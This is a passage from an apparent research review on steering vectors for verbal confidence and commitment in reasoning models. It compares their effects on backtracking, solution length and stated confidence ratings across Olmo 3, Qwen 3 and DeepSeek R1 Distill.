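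At each of these points, the researchers added a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference in average activations between high and low ratings as a confidence vector. For comparison, they made a commitment vector by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They then steered the model in both directions with each vector. The table shows the difference between the results for the two directions, first in the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But", and then in the confidence rating.

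| Model | Backtracking, confidence vector | Backtracking, commitment vector | Rating, confidence vector | Rating, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence and commitment vectors controlled backtracking about equally well, even though they were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers that mattered. Only the confidence vector had much effect on confidence.

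The words each vector promotes suggest a reason. When translated into tokens, Olmo's confidence vector pointed towards words like "flawless" and away from words like "questionable". The commitment vector pointed away from "However" and "But" and, in Olmo, towards the marker that ends the reasoning. The commitment vector may act directly on the next word without changing how the model rates its answer.

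The confidence vector also changed the length of solutions. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding it after an early proposal, the rest of the solution became 1,323 tokens shorter on average, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it made the rest 2,511 tokens longer. Adding a small amount from the start shortened solutions by 8 to 20 percent, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points on average, presumably because the model also became surer of its early mistakes.

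It is less clear whether models normally stop because they are confident. In Olmo and Qwen, the projection onto the confidence vector was higher when the model was about to commit, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the third model, the correlation was zero, although steering also worked in that model. Models also sometimes stopped with a phrase about how much time they had spent, and committed to an answer without being confident in it.

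### One confidence direction or several

Verbal confidence is the best candidate for a single direction within a model. Cheng and colleagues made a separate confidence vector from each of five datasets in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and within each model the vectors' cosine similarities were at least 0.85. Miao and Ungar found that a vector made from mathematics problems also changed the confidence Llama and Mistral stated on trivia, though the effect was weak in Qwen. These vectors also causally affect what models output and, in the reasoning models, what they do next.

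Linear probes can partly predict whether a model's answer is correct, but much of their success comes from the difficulty of the question or the probability of the answer. Correctness also doesn't seem to have a single direction. When Armstrong and colleagues applied a direction made from science questions to a test where models choose the most plausible ending for a text, three models scored 11 to 27 percentage points lower than without it. None of the steering experiments made a model more accurate by moving it towards "correct".

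The vector that makes a model sound sure, or stop checking its work, may carry little information about whether the model is right. Steering a model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor way to find its estimate of its own accuracy.

The backtracking experiments also give some evidence that the things people call confidence don't all share a single direction. If later layers read only one direction, the ratio between the change in the rating and the change in backtracking should be the same for every vector, at least for small edits. The commitment vector changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did, but it changed the rating only 9 to 29 percent as much. The comparison isn't exact, because Cheng and colleagues chose the best layer for each vector and each effect, and measured the two effects at different tokens. Repeating the comparison with small edits at one layer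 and one token, and adding a third vector for the probability of the answer, would show how many separate directions the model needs.
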